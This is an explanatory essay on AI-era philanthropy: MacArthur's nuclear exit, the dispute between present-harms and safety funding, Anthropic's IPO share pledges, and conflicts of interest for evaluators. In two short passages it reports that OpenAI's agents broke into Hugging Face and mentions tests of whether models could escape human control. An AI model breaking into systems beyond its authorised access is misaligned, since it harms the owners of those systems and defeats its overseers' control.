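Before the MacArthur Foundation helped launch Humanity AI, it was one of the main private funders of work to prevent nuclear war. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its support at $460 million over three decades. In its last full nuclear program, the foundation spent $100 million from 2015 to 2020, mainly to end the production of material that countries could use in weapons. It aimed for a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030.

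The consultancy ORS Impact evaluated the program in 2020 and found that recipients had contributed good policy proposals and small reductions in nuclear material, and had helped keep governments talking to one another. But it saw no "line-of-sight" from the grants to the goals for 2025 and 2030. According to MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. It spent a final $30 million by the end of 2023.

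MacArthur ended its nuclear program earlier than planned, though it did not claim that the danger had passed. The program was one of its "Big Bets", large programs with a time limit, and *Changing With the World Around Us* shows that the foundation planned to close others too, including one on Nigeria. People in the nuclear field complained that MacArthur could have chosen a different goal, since the evaluation had tested one strategy and not the value of all nuclear work.

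The decision shows that visible progress is a poor test of work to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, and MacArthur was spending $15 million a year. To match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, its grants had to save 3,000 expected lives a year, by reducing the yearly chance of war by three in 100,000. No evaluator could detect a change that small. MacArthur could reasonably doubt that its grants achieved even this, but missing the 2030 goal would not have shown that the grants had failed.

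In June 2022, Alexandra Toma estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, which now also funds AI safety, expected to contribute about $10 million a year, so the loss of MacArthur's funding would reduce the total by only about $5 million. Toma still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". MacArthur had made large, flexible grants over several years, and some of its recipients had few other major funders. Toma had long worked in nuclear philanthropy and was urging new donors to enter the field, so she had reason to stress the damage.

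A later evaluation supports part of her prediction. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) calls MacArthur the largest foundation remaining in the field and says it withdrew "at a sensitive moment". Nearly half of the ten core organisations it supported to the end had found some replacement money, but most worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few recipients said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of funding. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people into the field.

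MacArthur couldn't have foreseen in 2020 that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, but it kept to its decision after the invasion. When it announced Humanity AI, it was also hiring a director for its next Big Bet, "AI Opportunity", which deals with the economy and the workforce.

### The case for present harms

A good practical reason for foundations to work on harms that AI already causes is that they can see whether the work helps. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down 20,000 loan applicants a year, and a $500,000 audit makes the bank correct half of those decisions. The audit helps 10,000 people in its first year for $50 each, and anyone can check the number.

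In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that people who worry about a rogue AI often leave out biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and enormous energy use, or treat them as unimportant by comparison. She also thinks AI weakens democracy, because when a government office, school or court lets software make decisions, its staff lose skills and the public has fewer chances to argue with the people in charge. This harm can grow without a disaster to draw attention to it.

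Crary blames longtermism for making such neglect look virtuous. Technology billionaires fund institutes at famous universities, whose philosophers argue that humanity's distant future depends on advanced AI. The leaders of AI companies can then present their business as the most important cause, and the harm it does to people today as minor. She points out that Musk called Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written" and has described his own companies as philanthropy.

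Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, go further. In a 2024 paper, they trace the ambition to build human-level AI back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that supporters of that ambition use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety rules for those. Humanity AI's pooled fund gave $500,000 to Gebru's institute, DAIR.

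The charge about wealth has some force, since Tallinn and Moskovitz own shares in Anthropic. But an argument isn't false because a rich donor benefits from it. The charge also doesn't fit all the recipients, since MIRI wants to halt the companies' work. Tallinn himself funds restrictions that could cost him a fortune. Crary mentions Yudkowsky's wish to halt AI research but treats it as an extreme.

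She also doubts that language models will become agents, because she thinks agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. In July 2026, three months after her talk, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They could do damage even if they lacked agency in her sense.

Her deepest objection is to comparing causes by adding up well-being. In an earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she argued that nobody can recognise an injustice without knowing its history, so a calculation that ignores history will miss it. Longtermists also rank climate change below AI because climate change is less likely to kill everyone, even though it is already killing people, disproportionately in Indigenous and other non-white communities. A donor who agrees has a reason to support movements for social change, but still needs a way to choose between them.

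Peter Singer takes a position between the two sides. In a passage Crary quotes, he writes that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the outcome of a turning point in history, and will have done good even if there is no turning point. Because it does good either way, this kind of aid has an advantage over a gift to AI safety. But Singer's claim about turning points is harder to believe if the danger is an AI system that somebody builds in the next ten years.

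### Which problem has fewer advocates?

Effective altruists usually reply that people harmed today already have defenders. Workers have unions, artists can sue over stolen work, and rejected borrowers may get help from a regulator or a civil-rights group. Many of the people a future catastrophe would kill don't yet know they are in danger, and others haven't been born. They can't organise, so a donor's money may do more for them.

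That reply was stronger when AI safety had little funding. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, whereas Manifund expected the main AI-safety funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others have promised another $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and similar staff. So philanthropists who give specifically for AI now give much more to safety than to these other efforts.

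These totals leave out most of the effort on both sides. Courts, unions and governments deal with discrimination and unemployment outside AI philanthropy, and AI companies spend heavily on the safety of their own models. An extra million might do more good at a small labor group than at a well-funded safety institute, or less if the institute works on a far larger danger.

Palfrey's worry about a handful of companies applies whichever danger comes first. If a few people controlled very powerful AI, they might use it to discriminate, take over a government or release something they couldn't control. A law that lets outsiders inspect the systems and stop their use could help in all these cases.

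### Where the two programs overlap

The two groups of funders have begun to pay for similar work. The Freedom Track in Tallinn's 2025 round aimed to prevent concentrations of authority, an aim close to Humanity AI's theme of democracy. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for improving health and incomes in a world that transformative AI might reshape. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) puts the total on offer at $10 million to $30 million. The lower figure equals the amount of Humanity AI's open call, and both calls could fund work on AI's economic effects.

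Older foundations and AI-safety funders also both support outside tests of AI systems. Humanity AI's open call includes audits and evaluations that consider overlooked communities, while AI-safety funders mostly pay to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could itself escape human control. But none of the nine organisations that received $500,000 from Humanity AI's pooled fund was among the eight largest recipients in Tallinn's 2025 round.

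They disagree more sharply about who should have the technology. Humanity AI's open call favours projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the coalition wants communities to control their own AI. Tallinn wants off-switches, and nobody can switch off a dangerous open-weight model once thousands of people have copies.

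## Anthropic's founders and employees as donors

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, after pricing its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price according to KSL. Employees have pledged shares as well, and Anthropic adds some of its own to their gifts. It has also committed 5% of its stock to a new company called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

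Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares are now meant for the public good. Different people control these shares under different rules, and charities can count on some of them more than others.

### The founders' 80%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, founded Anthropic in 2021 with Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each holds between 241 million and 245 million shares, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The 80 per cent they have pledged comes to 1.36 billion shares in total, worth about $16 billion for each founder at the offer price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the seven pledges at a combined $37.8 billion when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledges have since tripled in value, though the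 percentage pledged has not increased.

Each founder chooses which charities to support and when. The pledges are revocable, like the Giving Pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a draft of the prospectus mentioned them. That makes the pledges harder to abandon quietly, but it doesn't give any charity a claim to the shares.

The founders' shares are also locked up, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, generally until Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings earlier, starting no later than about mid-May 2027. That 29% would be worth $41 billion at the offer price, so they could fulfil more than a third of the pledge by early summer.

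Outsiders will learn about some of these gifts. Directors and senior officers of a listed American company must report gifts of its shares within two business days, but they don't have to name the recipient. A founder who sets up a private foundation must publish its tax return, while one who gives through a donor-advised fund can keep the final recipients private.

### Employees' pledges and the company's match

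Anthropic matches its employees' share donations on unusually generous terms. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that people hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter and get a one-to-one match. With $10 million in vested shares, an early employee could therefore pledge $5 million and direct $20 million to charity, while a newer one could pledge $2.5 million and direct $5 million. About half of the employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

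Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites estimates from the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could be $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If every pledge is matched at one of the two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from people on the older terms.

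The employees choose the charities, and the total donated depends on whether they keep their promises. Since the company is matching gifts, a charity would presumably lose the match as well if an employee backed out. Money in a donor-advised fund can't be taken back, but the fund may hold it for years before any working charity receives it. Anthropic has partnered with providers of such funds, including Daffy.

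Employees can sell their shares sooner than the founders can. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. KSL reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

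Pledging shares also gives employees some power within the company. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of stock gives employees votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. Employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board. An employee might therefore pledge shares partly to influence the company, although the match is a much stronger incentive.

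### A fund that Anthropic owns

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the payout and disclosure rules for private foundations don't apply to it. The plan needed shareholders' approval (dpa-AFX, *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). UA.News reports that the fund's stake is nearly 850 million shares.

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Measured from the offer price, the first threshold is $124.50 a share, but the board doesn't have to add any shares when the price reaches it.

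Anthropic makes the fund's decisions, so it matters who controls Anthropic. The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic says the trustees own no shares, which gives them some independence when they choose directors. But the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not published its governing documents.

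Anthropic has promised to publish a public-benefit report and details of the fund's governance. It also says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. That second promise covers only those shares, and Anthropic has itself donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy.

When Anthropic announced the plan in October 2026, Dagens PS noted that the company had not explained how the fund would turn its shares into cash. The fund could sell them on the market, but the shares pledged by the founders, the employees, the company and the fund come to about 3 billion, three times the number in the public offering. Selling them quickly could push the price down. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which listed in May 2026, fell in September as insiders became free to sell.

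### If the share price halves

This table shows the value of each promise at 50%, 100% and 150% of the offer price. The values for the employees' own pledges are based on about 240 million shares, the number implied by TechCrunch's estimate.

| Promise | Shares, millions | At $41.50, $ billion | At $83, $ billion | At $124.50, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | 1,361 | 56 | 113 | 169 |
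| Employees' own pledges | 240 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Company's match | 550 | 23 | 46 | 68 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 | 35 | 71 | 106, or 148 with the extra 2% |

If the share price halved, the total would fall from about $249 billion to $125 billion, even if every donor kept their promises. The fund gains more from a rise than it loses from a fall. A 50% rise could more than double the fund's value, because its shares would be worth more and it might also receive more of them.

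A charity can't base its plans on any single column. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $97.17. That drop cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $20 billion, and the founders couldn't have sold any shares in between.

### Causes and first gifts

Kaplan says he and Dario Amodei became friends over philanthropy. As doctoral students on the same fellowship, they shared a car to an event and discussed on the way how to thoroughly investigate which charities do the most good. Kaplan joked in 2025 that they "had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse."

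Anthropic's founders and employees face the same question as effective altruists, and many of them have close ties to the movement, according to The New Indian Express. Transformer reports that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from it. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI-safety research and groups associated with effective altruism, which also supports global health and animal welfare. That forecast covers several thousand people with different preferences, most of whom joined after 2024.

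The first gifts linked to the listing were conventional. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on television that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Musk also plans to support. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. A spokesperson said the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

The company had already committed $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to TNW. At least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). This is useful to a food bank with no programmers, but it also teaches hundreds of charities to use Anthropic's product, so it is hard to separate from marketing.

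Anthropic has committed another $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs, and suggested the Public Benefit Fund might pay affected groups directly. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that research on cash transfers is encouraging but that identifying the people AI has affected may be harder. A translator who loses customers, for example, might blame AI, a recession or a cheaper competitor. Wolfolds thinks such payments should add to unemployment insurance and retraining rather than replace them.

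### How charities are preparing

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. One is that recipients need a phone to receive a digital transfer. GiveDirectly sells them one for about $15 and usually subtracts the cost from the first payment. If it gave each household $1,000, an extra $1 billion would reach almost a million households, and it might have to find several hundred thousand phones. It has raised investment this year to build a supply chain. Its president, Nick Allardice, told KSL that he felt a "level of cautious optimism".

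The Wild Animal Initiative funds research on the welfare of wild animals, but few scientists study the subject, a problem that buying equipment can't solve. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, expects "quite a bit" of new money for animal advocacy and thinks midsize donors will be especially important. He has got to know a couple of Anthropic employees but has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful", because many other people will soon be contacting the company's future billionaires.

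Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that charities for other unusual causes have also been talking to AI employees. The fundraising consultant Laura McGarry thinks that charities with existing relationships will do best, and that those that appear only after the payday may look transactional. This favours causes that effective altruists already know over charities such as local hospices, which are unlikely to have met AI employees years earlier.

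Wolfolds warns that nonprofits tend to change their programs to follow "where the money is", so other causes could be neglected. The danger is greatest in small fields. If a donor who likes one kind of animal research offers a laboratory ten times its budget, the laboratory will probably do that kind of research.

### Longview and other advisers

Shorb thinks relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more than relationships with donors. Someone who worked on training software last year may have to give away $50 million with no staff or grantmaking experience. According to estimates in Mint, nearly 600 Anthropic employees each hold more than $100 million in shares.

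Longview Philanthropy specialises in advising such donors, and Manifund expected it to direct about $200 million to AI safety in 2026. Such an adviser asks what the donor cares about, investigates organisations, recommends grants and may later check how the money was used. Longview also pools donors' money, which suits people who trust its staff and don't want to choose each grant. A wealth manager, by contrast, can explain how to donate shares but usually has no opinion on whether a biosecurity laboratory does good work.

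There may not be enough advisers. Coefficient Giving has given about $8 billion in more than 6,000 grants, an average of about $1.3 million each. Donors would have to make about 28,000 grants of that size every year to distribute $37 billion annually. They could make larger grants, but few organisations in AI safety or animal welfare can absorb $50 million. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and doesn't happen automatically.

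Advisers can also undo some of the benefit of having many donors. If 300 employees each provide a small part of a research institute's budget, the institute can withstand the loss of any one of them. But if they all follow one adviser's recommendations, a single bad review could lead all 300 to stop giving. Advisers know the field partly because they know the people in it, so the favouritism that worried critics of Tallinn's fund could arise here too.

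### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known forecast in an essay of May 2026. She described AI wealth as a third wave of American philanthropy, after the industrial fortunes of Carnegie's time and the internet fortunes. TNW explains that she valued the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, and assumed that they would pay out 10% a year:

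$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

That is more than Americans gave to either international affairs or the arts in 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, rounded it to $40 billion and compared it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. He also noted that it would be less than a tenth of American giving.

The listing broadly confirmed her estimate of the assets. At the offer price, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges and the match are worth about $179 billion. The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion at the end of 2025, which brings the total to $346 billion. Her essay came before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, which would add $71 billion.

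Her assumed payout rate of 10% is much more doubtful. A private foundation has to spend only 5%. The OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, or about 0.6% of its assets. At 10%, it would have to give away nearly $17 billion. If it spends only $1 billion and the others pay out 10%, her total falls to about $21 billion. Anthropic's founders generally can't transfer any shares before spring 2027, so their 10% can't start until then.

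Ransohoff's estimate also depends on the assets continuing to grow. If the share price stayed flat and donors gave away 10% of their remaining assets each year, annual giving would fall from $37 billion to about $22 billion in the sixth year and $14 billion in the tenth. Ransohoff noted that giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. To reach that amount, donors would have to give away 13.5% of $740 billion in a year, and the shares could just as easily lose half their value as double.

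More basically, historians question whether rich people give away what they promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Most of the original signatories of the Giving Pledge grew richer after they signed. Carnegie gave away most of his fortune, but Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his in railroads, donated little beyond $1 million to start Vanderbilt University.

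Soskis does think this group may behave differently. People who believe that AI brings both "extreme peril" and great promise have an unusual reason to give quickly. Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares in advance, and unlike the Giving Pledge, the match penalizes them for backing out. Even so, most of the staff's wealth isn't pledged. If everyone in the estimates reported by Mint held only the minimum for their bracket, the staff would own about $84 billion, nearly four times what they have pledged. Ransohoff's figure is best understood as a scenario in which these donors give at twice the legal minimum for foundations every year and their shares keep their value.

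### Auditors paid with AI shares

Donors pay for much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies, and a growing number of those donors own shares in the companies. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two other researchers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, so a reader could suspect Redwood of being too hard on OpenAI as easily as too soft, though no evidence suggests that it was either.

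The conflict would exist even if every donor were unselfish. An early Anthropic employee might have $100 million in shares and have pledged half of them to charity. With the match, her charities should get $200 million. If an evaluator published a finding that lowered the share price by 2%, she would lose $1 million on the shares she is keeping, and her charities would lose $4 million. She may care far more about the second loss. An evaluator that hopes for a grant from her therefore has a reason to word its findings carefully, even if she never asks it to.

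Some older foundations have also had a financial stake in Anthropic. The leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network wrote in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024) that their organizations had bought shares in the company alongside the Nathan Cummings Foundation. They hoped to encourage a company that shared their aims while earning a return. Both organizations later joined Humanity AI, which exists partly to give outsiders more power over companies like Anthropic.

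Fore (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has expressed a similar concern about AI workers putting money before mission, and that Anthropic now raises the subject in job interviews. Mowshowitz complained that the company's prospectus played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If share prices can affect how the founders describe the risk, they could also affect which critics the founders fund.

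TNW argues that if a fall in AI shares cut the budget for audits, it would do so just when audits are most needed. This is true if the shares fall because of a terrible accident, but if they fall because AI progress has stalled, there is less to audit. If progress is faster than anyone expected, the shares will probably rise, and safety groups will have more money when the danger is greatest. Some donors regard this as a reason to hold AI shares on purpose. Their argument works only if they can sell in time and are willing to pay for criticism of companies whose shares they own.

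Donors have several ways to reduce the conflict. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. This addresses the charge of greed, but the couple still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, because the nonprofit would then have more to give away. Coefficient's newer practice of giving such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation works better, since a malaria charity doesn't judge AI companies.

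The simplest remedy is for a donor-advised fund to exchange its Anthropic shares for a broad mix of investments, so that a critical report can't cost it much. Donors can also fund evaluators several years in advance, so that an evaluator doesn't need anyone's approval in the year it publishes. Evaluators can refuse money from the companies' shareholders, as the Future of Life Institute refuses money from Anthropic, but few have an endowment like the institute's.

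Berger, who thinks the alternatives to philanthropy are worse, told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Anthropic has begun to pay for scrutiny directly. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and both expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator paid by the company it evaluates has an even clearer conflict of interest than one whose donor owns some shares in that company, so independent donors are still useful for checking the evaluators' work.

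### Giving now or later

A donor who expects transformative AI within a few years has a strong reason to give quickly, because research finished after dangerous systems arrive is too late to help, however much the donor's investments have grown in the meantime. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. A donor who expects this plan to succeed soon should not design a foundation to last for a century.

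The choice depends on how fast the money grows, how likely the chance to help is to disappear, and how much an extra dollar will achieve next year. Let *r* be the yearly return, *h* the chance that it will be too late in a year's time, and *m* the good done by a dollar next year as a fraction of the good it does now. Waiting a year is better if

(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)*m* > 1

If the return is 7%, a dollar achieves as much later as it does now, and the chance of being too late is 5%, the left side is 1.02, so the donor should narrowly prefer to wait. If that chance is 20%, the left side is 0.86, and the donor should give now.

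The large expected increase in donations lowers *m*, which strengthens the case for giving sooner. Manifund's figures imply that the main funders will give more than three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. If the total good done rises with the square root of the money, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves only 56% of what it would have achieved a year earlier. Before the listing, some effective altruists outside Anthropic considered giving from their savings for this reason, and also so that charities could hire and train people in time to use the larger sums.

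Donors also have good reasons to wait. AI may soon do much of the research that people do today, and if a dollar bought twice as much safety research next year, that would more than cancel the effect of the extra funding. Donors will also know more by then about which dangers are real. The FTX Future Fund hurried because its staff expected far more money later, and its recipients suffered when the money stopped. A new donor who spends a year learning may waste much less, and can keep the money in a donor-advised fund in the meantime. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, expects AI workers to give quickly, but his company would benefit if they did.

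The argument is different for aid to the poor. A child who needs a malaria net this winter can't wait for better evidence about AI. If AI will make poor countries much richer in ten years, a dollar probably does more good now, while people there are still poor. If AI takes away their jobs instead, the need will be greater later, and a donor might want to hold some money back. Peter Singer told KSL that the new fortunes were "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty, so he presumably would not want to wait long.

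Donors can also fund different kinds of work at different times. It makes sense to fund a group that trains researchers first, because its students take years to become useful. A campaign for a new law can wait until there is a bill to support. Anthropic's founders have less choice about timing than most donors. Even a founder certain that AI would transform the world by 2028 would have to wait until about May 2027 to transfer the first 29% of his shares, and until about November to transfer the rest.
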